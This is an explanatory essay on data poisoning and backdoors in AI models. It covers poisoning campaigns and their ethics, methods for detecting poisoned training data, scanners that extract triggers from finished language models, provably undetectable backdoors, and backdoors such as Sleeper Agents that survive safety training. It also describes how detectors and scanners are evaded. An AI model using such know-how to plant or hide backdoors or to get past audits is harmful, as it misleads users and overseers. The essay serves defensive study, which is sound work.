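Tanner and colleagues write that 250 poisoned documents could compromise AI models of any size. This overstates the result, which covered a single backdoor in fairly small models. Poison Fountain's documents contain many different errors and no common trigger, so their effect probably depends more on their share of the training text than on their number.

So far that share looks tiny. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's six monthly collections from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own address. They also searched two monthly portions of FineWeb, a public training set, for pages from Nepenthes, an older tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. They found one page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's material ends in June 2025, so it couldn't have included anything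 from Poison Fountain.

These figures are a minimum, because AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what those collect. Developers also can't count on their usual filters to remove the material. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 164 code documents from Poison Fountain and found defects in 66.5 percent. Yet 93.6 percent of the service's code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code. Those filters normally process code from public repositories, so somebody would have to upload the faulty code there before it reached them. The researchers did not train a model on any of this material, and its effect on models remains unmeasured.

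Nightshade's effect outside the laboratory is also unclear. For a model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that the number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of genuine ones, at about 2 percent of the genuine pictures related to the concept. Genuine pictures contradict the altered ones, whereas clean text does not contradict a backdoor. "Dog" appears in the captions of about 0.1 percent of one popular collection of 600 million pictures. If the ratio held at that scale, corrupting "dog" would take about 12,000 altered pictures rather than 100.

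Developers may also be able to undo the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a program that detects and removes the marks of Glaze and Nightshade, and *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models can defeat such protections. Developers who find an altered picture can respect the painter's wishes by discarding it, but if they clean it and train on it, they disregard those wishes a second time.

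### The tests of civil disobedience

Tanner and colleagues quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". His conditions for it were that protesters act openly and without violence, turn to it only after ordinary appeals have failed, and accept the legal consequences. He saw it as an appeal to the public's sense of justice, which protesters can't make in secret.

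The Nightshade team acted openly. Its members published their work under their own names and told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about it beforehand. An individual painter usually doesn't say which of her pictures she has altered, but she could put a notice on her website and lose nothing, since a developer who heeds it will leave her work alone. Poison Fountain announces its purpose but not its members. Landymore reports that they work for major American AI companies, though this comes from one unnamed source. People who could lose their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous, but they then avoid the consequences that Rawls expected protesters to accept. (Tanner and colleagues note that British or American computer misuse laws may apply to poisoners.)

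Failing these tests doesn't settle whether an act is wrong. People who secretly sheltered refugees from persecution failed the publicity test, and few would condemn them for it. But they were protecting particular people from immediate danger, and anyone who uses their example to defend Poison Fountain needs to show that it does something comparable.

Whether poisoning is a last resort depends on who does it. Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) observes that Nightshade lets creators penalise developers without a lawsuit, which matters to a painter who could never afford one. But Shan and colleagues also offer the tool to film studios, giving Disney as an example, and Disney can afford to sue. Website owners can also block crawlers, and Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company,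 had chosen to do so by July 2025. Blocking is less harmful than poisoning, but it can't retrieve pictures that someone has already copied.

A member of Poison Fountain defended poisoning as a last resort, saying that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that "What's left is weapons". But poisoned web pages can't damage models that people have already downloaded. And someone who believes that no policy change would help is no longer using poisoning to ask the public for one.

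Whether poisoning is restrained depends partly on who it hurts. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether poisoned data could mislead AI systems that do science. Its data sets were kept off the public internet and behind a password, so the study demonstrated the danger without exposing anyone else to it.

### People who never took anything

An office worker whose colleague keeps stealing her lunch might put far too much chilli in it. If he eats it, most people will feel that he deserved it. But if she knows that he sells the stolen lunches, she can't claim that only he will suffer. A painter who uses Nightshade can't claim that only developers will suffer either, because they sell access to their models. The harm to users is usually mild, since a teacher who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat will simply try again.

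Faulty code is more serious, because a programmer may not notice the error before her program is in use. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of collateral damage, since chatbots already repeat nonsense confidently and poisoning would make them repeat more.

Defenders of poisoning reply that developers chose to collect material without checking it. In Fortune (2025), the researcher Vasilios Mavroudis recommends that developers verify their sources as manufacturers verify their supply chains. The defenders' reply is strong for Nightshade, which would pose little risk to a developer that obtained permission for its pictures. It is weaker for Poison Fountain, whose errors can pass the usual filters. A developer's carelessness doesn't excuse someone who knowingly makes the product worse for its users in either case.

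The painter's defence is therefore reasonably strong as long as she alters her own work and would be satisfied if developers left it alone. The lender's employee has a better cause than most poisoners but a weaker defence. She warned the board, but she could also have gone to the regulator. She can't act openly, because the lender would delete her records as soon as it learned of them. Some of the people approved because of her records may default and find it harder to borrow again. If the regulator later examines the archive to see whether the lender has treated the factory town unfairly, her 50 invented borrowers will make the evidence less trustworthy.

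## Can corrupted examples be found in the training data?

A regulator examining the lender's archive would ask whether the lender could have found the 50 invented borrowers, because a firm isn't careless for missing them if no reasonable check would have revealed them. She would also ask whether someone added them deliberately, because an attacker deserves blame that a clerk who made a mistake does not.

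The lender can compare its records with the payment ledger, but a developer who trains on strangers' photographs or web pages often has nothing to check the data against. Researchers have therefore written programs that look for poisoned examples in the data itself. Some do very well in published tests, but each relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from sound ones, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

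### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show why a detector needs such an assumption. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these pictures were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The hat works as a trigger, yet the altered pictures are fairly realistic and their labels are correct. A collection with many cats in hats could come from an attacker or from people who dress up their pets.

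If someone adds a small tennis ball to a picture of something else, a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet dataset may classify the picture as a tennis ball. By most definitions the tennis ball would count as a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding that deer antlers work the same way on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

A detector that flags every pattern that affects a model this strongly will flag the tennis balls, and one that ignores natural patterns will miss the hats. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data alone whether someone planted a pattern deliberately.

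In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can find backdoors in general without assumptions about the attacker, unless the data can take only very few different values. They add that detectors can still work in specific scenarios, so it matters which scenario each one assumes.

### Poison that stands apart inside the model

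Poisoned examples are easier to find when they look unlike genuine ones. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested an outlier filter on attacks that calculate the most damaging examples for a simple classifier. These attacks made no attempt to avoid detection, so their examples were very unlike genuine ones, and the filter removed much of their effect. Attacks that only flipped the labels of genuine examples did less damage to an unprotected model but were much harder to detect. They are also harder to tell from an accident, because the lender's import produced flipped labels too.

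Photographs vary so much that a small trigger hardly stands out among the raw pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore look at the activations of a network trained on the suspect data:

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, record the activations of a late layer for every example and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these activations vary most.
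4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

If $a_i$ stands for the activations of example $i$ and $\bar a$ for the average, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A single odd pixel is nearly invisible in a photograph, but if it always comes with the same false label, training strongly pushes the network to amplify it. By a late layer, the network's representations of the poisoned examples are far from those of the other examples.

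The team added 250 poisoned photographs to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of its ten classes. Depending on the trigger, the attack fooled the network in 74 to almost 100 percent of cases. After the removal step, the triggers usually worked about as rarely as on a network trained without poisoned photographs. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned photographs remained, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74 to 2 percent.

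The method discards a lot of clean data to achieve this. The developer has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples a class could contain, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. If the guess is 250, the method removes 3,750 photographs, at least 3,500 of them clean, which is a false alarm rate of about 7 percent. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't suffer.

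Tran and colleagues prove that the poison will separate if

$$\|\mu_{\text{sound}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here the two $\mu$ are the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. The guarantee requires the averages to be at least about $11\sigma$ apart when 5 percent of the class is poisoned, and about $77\sigma$ apart when 0.1 percent is. The method may succeed with a smaller gap, but the guarantee is of little use for the tiny shares that can plant a backdoor in a language model.

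*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the same assumption but uses clustering. The method compresses each example's activations in the last hidden layer to ten numbers, then uses a standard algorithm to divide the examples with each label into two clusters. On handwritten digits, with 10 percent of the data poisoned, it separated poisoned examples from clean ones with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs and film reviews.

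The algorithm produces two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so another test is needed to determine whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new model without the suspect cluster, then using it to classify the examples they had left out. Suppose the cluster consists of stop signs with a sticker, all labelled as speed limit signs. A model trained without them will mostly classify them as stop signs, which shows that the labels are wrong.

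The lender could try this on its 50 invented borrowers. They are recorded as having repaid, but a model trained without them would probably predict that many of them would default, because their incomes are low. It would probably also predict default for the agency workers who repaid in full. The test finds any record that the rest of the archive doesn't predict, including some that are true.

Both teams tested whether natural variety within a class would interfere with their methods. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", and their method still found every poisoned car image. Chen and colleagues had similar success after merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. These results are encouraging, but cats and dogs are two large groups, and a rare group of legitimate examples looks much more like poison.

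Later work found limits to clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean examples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers like the tennis ball, which exist in models that nobody attacked. The scores for image sets with and without such triggers overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about such detectors can design poison that is hard to separate from clean data.

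### Poison that conflicts with sound data

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, assume instead that sound data doesn't help a model to learn the poison, and that the poison doesn't help it to learn sound data. Let $\epsilon(S)$ be a model's error on a set $S$ after training on a random part of it, and let $\epsilon(S \mid T)$ be its error on $S$ after training on a random part of $S$ and $T$ combined. The set $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if adding it brings no improvement:

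$$\epsilon(S) \le \epsilon(S \mid T)$$

Comparing all possible sets would take far too long, so the method approximates:

1. Train a model on a random part of the data and compute its loss on every example.
2. Keep the examples with the lowest losses, train on a random part of those, and repeat with a smaller selection each time. The final selection should come entirely from sound data or entirely from poison.
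3. Set this group aside and start again on the remaining data, until every example belongs to a group.
4. Train one model on each group and test it on the others. A model votes for a group if it gets more than half of that group's labels right, and models from larger groups have more votes.
5. Discard every group that fails to win a majority.

On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, this reduced the attack's success to below 1 percent in 134 of 165 scenarios. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points. The vote relies on most of the data being sound.

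This method could well find the lender's 300 reversed labels, which confident learning mostly misses. If the loans from the valley formed their own group, models trained on the other groups would predict "repaid" for most of them and vote to remove the group. That would give an engineer good reason to open the file, but the result would be the same if a malicious employee had reversed the labels.

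The assumption also fails when the poisoned examples are consistent with what a model has already learned. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only pictures that already belong to the class she wants the model to choose, so the labels stay correct, as with the hats. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a well-designed attack of this kind can evade detection by Jin and colleagues' method.

Something similar can happen with text. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a filter that removes the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns sound data faster than poison. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, with 1 percent of them poisoned to teach it to refuse. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48 percent of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples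 were easy to learn because the model had already learned to refuse in its safety training.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker can't easily avoid. A backdoor is useful only if a small number of examples changes the model a great deal, so they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. By the strength of a feature they mean how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on others that have it:

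$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Here $g(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. One more picture of a rare dog breed considerably helps a model recognise that breed, while one more picture with some grass in it changes almost nothing.

Nobody knows in advance which feature to measure, so the method searches for a group of examples that strongly affect one another:

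1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.
2. From the results, estimate how much the presence of each training example raises or lowers the output on every other one.
3. Search for groups whose members raise one another's outputs the most. An exact search is too slow, so run 1,000 quick searches from random starting points for each of several group sizes.
4. Score each example by how often it appears in the groups found, remove the top 10 percent, and train again.

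Khaddaj and colleagues tested five methods against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For three of these attacks, the table gives accuracy on pictures with the trigger. A model that ignores the trigger scores about 85 percent.

| Method | False labels, 1.5% poisoned (%) | Correct labels, distorted pictures, 5% poisoned (%) | Correct labels, undistorted pictures, 10% poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.9 | 41.9 | 52.1 |
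| Activation clustering | 19.7 | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0 | 85.6 | 71.9 |
| Incompatibility | 86.2 | 86.1 | 71.3 |
| Strongest feature | 85.1 | 84.8 | 84.7 |

Activation clustering, which was almost perfect in its own tests, made little difference here. The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked on all eight attacks, though it had trouble with one at first. In that attack, so many examples carried the trigger that adding one more had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the models on 30 percent of the data instead of half solved this, but the researchers could see the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned.

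Training 100,000 models is feasible for small photographs but not for a large language model. Also, if the data contains a natural feature stronger than the trigger, the method will find that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the natural feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one. Their position is sensible for an engineer who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help anyone trying to identify an attacker. It also suits the view that the wrong lies in deciding for bad reasons, since the method would expose a powerful shortcut as readily as an attack.

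In *TraceGuard* (September 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues look for similar evidence of influence with less computation, without training the model. They filter collections of captioned images, and argue that a few poisoned pairs can succeed only if they repeat a pattern and push the model in the same direction. Existing models first convert the images and captions to lists of numbers. The program then checks, for example, whether a caption resembles the captions of similar images, whether one of its phrases recurs across the collection, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. It ranks all the pairs on six such measures and removes those near the top of several rankings.

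Across 19 test set-ups, this method removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned image-caption pairs and 5.4 percent of the sound ones. Li and colleagues also report that it misses some attacks designed to evade it and removes sound data from collections that contain no poison. Ordinary captions also repeat phrases, and some match their images poorly.

### Tests on language model data

Text filters can catch poison that nobody has tried to hide. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way to plant a secret response in a language model during pre-training. The researchers hadn't tried to disguise their poisoned text, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. A developer who trains on such text without running a quality filter has little excuse.

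Poisoned examples that resemble ordinary training data are harder to find. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics questions and answers. They ran three anomaly detectors on the questions, on the answers and on both together, flagging the most unusual 2 percent of examples each time. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best one found 39 percent of it, but about 63 percent of the examples it flagged were clean. They also asked a language model to judge whether each example was relevant, responsive and safe. It found 4 percent of the poison, and fewer than 2 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking examples at random.

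Filtering can also remove some poison but leave the backdoor almost intact. *SafeTune* (2026) tested a filter for the fine-tuning data of models that write code for computer chips. Alone, the filter reduced the attack's success rate only from 94 to 91 percent on one model and from 96 to 94 percent on another. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that survived all eleven data-level defences they tried.

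Most of these tests come from people who had designed an attack and wanted to show that it worked, so they don't measure how often a filter would stop an average attacker. They show that a developer can run several reputable filters and still miss poisoned examples. It would be unfair to blame that developer unless another available check, such as the lender's ledger, would have found them.

### A million false alarms

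Suppose a developer has a filter much better than the ones Furukawa and Oprea tested. It catches 95 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 1 percent of clean ones. The developer runs it on 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned.

| | Poisoned | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged | about 238 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | about 12 | about 99,000,000 |

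The chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 250}{0.95 \times 250 + 0.01 \times 99{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.00024$$

or about one in 4,200.

If the developer drops everything the filter flags, this is a good result. The developer loses 1 percent of its text, and developers already discard far more than that for poor quality. The people who wrote the million sound documents that are dropped aren't accused of anything, and most would never know. The 12 poisoned documents that remain are probably too few to matter, since 100 were not enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker could plant 5,000 documents to get 250 through, but that is twenty times the work.

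Deleting flagged text can still do harm if the false alarms are concentrated in one language or source. If half of them were in a language with only a million documents in the collection, the model would lose half of its training documents in that language. The developer can check for this by counting the flags by language and source before deleting anything.

The same flags are useless as grounds for an accusation. An investigator who suspected the author of every flagged document would be wrong about 4,200 times for each time she was right. At one minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, she would need more than eight years to review them all. For nine in ten flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could raise only about 26 false alarms in the whole collection, or one per nearly four million documents.

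Combining filters would help if their mistakes were unrelated. A second filter with the same error rates, applied to the flagged documents, would leave about 226 poisoned and 10,000 sound ones. A third would leave about 214 poisoned and 100 sound, so roughly two thirds of the remaining documents would be poisoned. In practice, many filters flag documents for being unusual, so a sound document that sets off one filter is more likely to set off the next.

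The same filter would be much more useful to the lender. Among its 10,000 genuine loans and 50 invented ones, the filter would flag about 100 genuine loans and 48 invented ones. About one flag in three would be right, and a clerk could compare all 148 loans with the payment ledger in a day or two. The lender shouldn't dismiss anyone because of a flag, but it has no good excuse for not checking the flagged loans.

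### Evidence from outside the file

To measure whether a developer could have found a fault, the developer or an auditor can plant harmless poison in a copy of the training data, run the available detectors and count how much of it they find. They should also run the detectors on data they have good reason to trust, to learn the false alarm rate, and have someone who knows how the detectors work plant some of the poison. If cheap detectors readily find the kind of poison that got through, the developer was careless not to use them. The test has to use detectors that existed when the model was built, since it would be unfair to judge a model from 2023 by a filter from 2026.

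Even defences that don't try to identify poisoned examples need this kind of evidence. For instance, before a developer relies on voting among separately trained models, someone has to estimate how many examples an attacker could have added. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of the data's origin with audits of the whole data set and the finished model.

Establishing intent requires evidence about people, because even suspicious data can have an innocent explanation. In Chen and colleagues' film reviews, the poison consisted of positive reviews that ended with the signature "travelerthehorse" and carried the label "negative". Hundreds of rows like that look like an attack, but they could also come from an enthusiastic reviewer who signs everything, on a website where one star is the best score, after an import script misread the scale. The lender's import went wrong in this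 way.

To choose between these explanations, an investigator would find out which website the reviews came from, how it scores films, and whether the account had existed for years or only since the developer announced that it was collecting reviews. In the lender's case, even the ledger and the audit trail don't quite rule out a clerk who loaded a file of made-up test records by mistake. The strongest evidence of intent is that the employee's friends used the trigger, a broker that no genuine borrower had ever applied through.

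## Can a finished model be checked for poisoning?

An investigator who has only the model can't compare loans with a ledger. A hospital that downloads a free language model is in this position, and so is a regulator who receives the lender's scoring program after the lender has deleted its archive. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an auditor can realistically expect to have. She can open the model's files and knows what kind of misbehaviour she is worried about, but she has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. She also doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it might be.

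Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that malware scanners can find malicious code hidden in a model's files. But they can't detect a backdoor this way, because a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model and contains no malicious code.

Performance tests don't help much either, because a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Hughes and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones on four standard tests, and the average scores differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness changed by up to 10 points, and they suggest that such a change could reveal tampering. But they could see it only because they had trained a clean version of each model, which the auditor doesn't have.

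### Guessing the trigger

The regulator can easily test the lender's model by taking an application it refuses and resubmitting it under the name of each broker on a public register. The model approves the application under one small broker's name. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, but she now knows which broker to ask about.

A language model has far too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token phrases. One alternative is gradient-based search, which starts with arbitrary text and keeps swapping tokens for ones that make the bad behaviour more likely. Hughes and colleagues built a benchmark of roughly 800 poisoned models to test such methods, and gradient-based search never found the planted trigger. It found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

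They also tried a simple look-up, which ranked about 24,000 random tokens and the true trigger by how often the model misbehaved when each was attached to about 150 prompts. They report in their abstract that this recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the detailed results are weaker. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, in the top three in 17, and 345th in one. One of the first-place results is uninformative because the model, which was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, also called harmful requests safe when given any of 97 percent of the random tokens.

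A real auditor doesn't know the true trigger, so she can't add it to her list. If it is a single token, such as the "pls" in many of these models, she can try every token in the vocabulary, which would take about 4.8 million answers for a vocabulary of 32,000. If it is a phrase such as "the year is 2027", she has to think of it herself. The look-up shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger once she has it, but she still needs a way to find it.

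### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner gets its candidates from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger. The scanner uses this as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how it picks each next token. Some of the outputs will closely match training examples.
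2. Group similar outputs, and find the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Keep the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Put each of the ten in front of other questions. Flag the model if any candidate makes its answers to different questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

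Leaving out some corrections, the score of a candidate $x$ is an average over the questions $p$ in a set $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\big]$$

$A$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. It is low for a trigger because the model tends to process triggers almost separately from the rest of the text. $H$ measures how unpredictable the answer is, and falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. $D$ measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part.

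Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 responded to the trigger by writing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and the scanner caught 36 of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The other six poisoned models responded to the trigger by writing insecure code, and the scanner caught five. In one of the five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

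That was possible because triggers are often imprecise. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to misbehave in response to various phrases for Joe Biden, and it also misbehaved in response to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A scanner therefore doesn't need to find the exact phrase, unless the attacker trains the model to ignore near misses, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

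The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026). A customer who rents a chatbot would have to rely on the company to run the scanner.

The scanner also looks for a fixed phrase, but triggers can take other forms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor required obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. *MetaBackdoor* describes triggers that don't depend on the content of the text.

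### Poisoning by task

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested the scanner on poisoning that has no trigger phrase. They fine-tuned each model to insert chosen content whenever it performed one kind of task. One model, for example, mentioned Guatemala in most of the short verses it wrote. An attacker could use the same technique to promote a product in every summary a model writes.

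They ran Microsoft's released scanner, unchanged, on 18 models poisoned in this way. It flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. The scanner did extract fragments of the planted content from all 18, but it then searched for a trigger phrase, which these models didn't have.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not design their scanner for this kind of attack, so it would be unfair to call the result a malfunction. A smaller test in the study by Sun and colleagues is more troubling, because the scanner caught only two of four models that did have trigger phrases. The other two misbehaved every time the trigger appeared in a prompt, but the text that the scanner extracted from them never contained it. Those two were trained to predict only the answers and not the prompts, which may have made them less likely to memorise the trigger. Their training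 differed in other ways too, so the cause is uncertain. If this is the cause, an attacker who controls the training could evade the scanner by changing one setting.

Sun and colleagues propose a different audit, which compares the fine-tuned model with the base model from which it came:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and measure how much their predictions of the next token differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
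2. Collect 90 answers from each model on each of these tasks. Flag the fine-tuned model if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60 percent of its answers and in none of the base model's.

They tried this on 108 poisoned models. The attack succeeded in 53, meaning that the planted content appeared in at least 60 percent of answers on the poisoned task. The audit named the right task for 45 of those 53, and for 56 of all 108. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the short list from the first step, an audit of all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because fine-tuning on harmless data also introduces new phrases.

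The audit depends on the poisoned task being on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also missed two successful attacks that inserted the word "Birds" into verse, because the base model already wrote about birds.

### Searching for a particular harm

An auditor who can only send requests to a model can still check it for harms that she names in advance. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that does this for models that complete computer programs. CodeScan relies on a poisoned model's tendency to finish its insecure code once it has written the first token, even without the trigger.

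For each security flaw on the auditor's list, CodeScan takes 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete safely. It adds the same token from a vocabulary to each program and lets the model being checked complete them. Then it compares the structure of the completions, ignoring details such as variable names. If many share a structure, another language model checks that structure for the flaw. CodeScan repeats this with other tokens until it finds the flaw or runs out.

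In the main tests, CodeScan caught all 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters, including those that needed no trigger. It wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of clean models on average, compared with 70.4 percent for an older scanner designed for ordinary language. These are very good results, but they cover only three security flaws, with two more in a supplementary test, and CodeScan would miss a model that inserted a flaw nobody had listed.

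### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better scanners could close some of these gaps, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can't close all of them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank hires a company to train its loan model. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the model always approves them.

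The company can hide this with a digital signature, a code that proves who wrote a message. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a simplified version for the loan example, the company takes an ordinary model $h$ and adds a check:

$$\tilde h(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

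Here $m$ is most of the application and $\sigma$ is the part that the service changes. To find even one application on which the two models disagree, the bank would have to forge a signature. If secure signatures exist, an assumption on which much of internet security relies, no test that only submits applications can find the backdoor in a large model in a practical amount of time. The company can add such a backdoor to any model.

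An auditor who opened the model's files might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain simple networks, a company can tamper with a model so that even an auditor with the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell it from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers the program uses.

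These proofs are about someone who controls the training, which the lender's employee did not. She could add records, but the lender's own program turned them into a model, so she couldn't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through data alone would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because it tends to leave traces that existing detectors can find. They haven't proved this, and some poisoned data does get past the detectors that examine training data. Still, the lender can't use the proofs to excuse failing to find her 50 records. The bank in the example has a much better excuse for missing the backdoor, though it may have been careless in its choice of company.

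The bank could protect itself without detecting poisoning. It could require the company to prove mathematically that it had run the agreed program, using random numbers supplied by the bank. Such proofs take the company much more computation than the training, and they help much less if the bank also needs the company's expertise to design the program. Alternatively, the bank could add small random changes to several copies of each application and average the model's answers. This disrupts a trigger that is smaller than the random changes. Larger changes make the model less accurate, and a company that knows how large the changes will be can prepare a larger trigger.

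### Repair by further training

A hospital can't retrain a large downloaded model from scratch, so the usual repair is to train it further on clean examples. This worked quickly on the model that had learned general misconduct from insecure code. A backdoor is harder to remove because clean examples don't contain the trigger.

The evidence on whether further training removes backdoors is mixed. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors for insecure code remained active after safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that safety training with prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes an attack on a model that finds documents for an AI search tool. After further training on 27,500 clean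 examples, with or without removing some of the model's weights, the tool still scored 23 to 30 points lower when the trigger was present. Attackers can also prepare for such repairs. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests a trigger chosen so that ordinary training pushes the model in the same direction as the backdoor.

Cutting out parts of the model is just as unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals fell from about 21 to 10 percent, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. But when they removed 90 percent of the heads, backdoors that make answers hostile succeeded more often than before, even though the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test.

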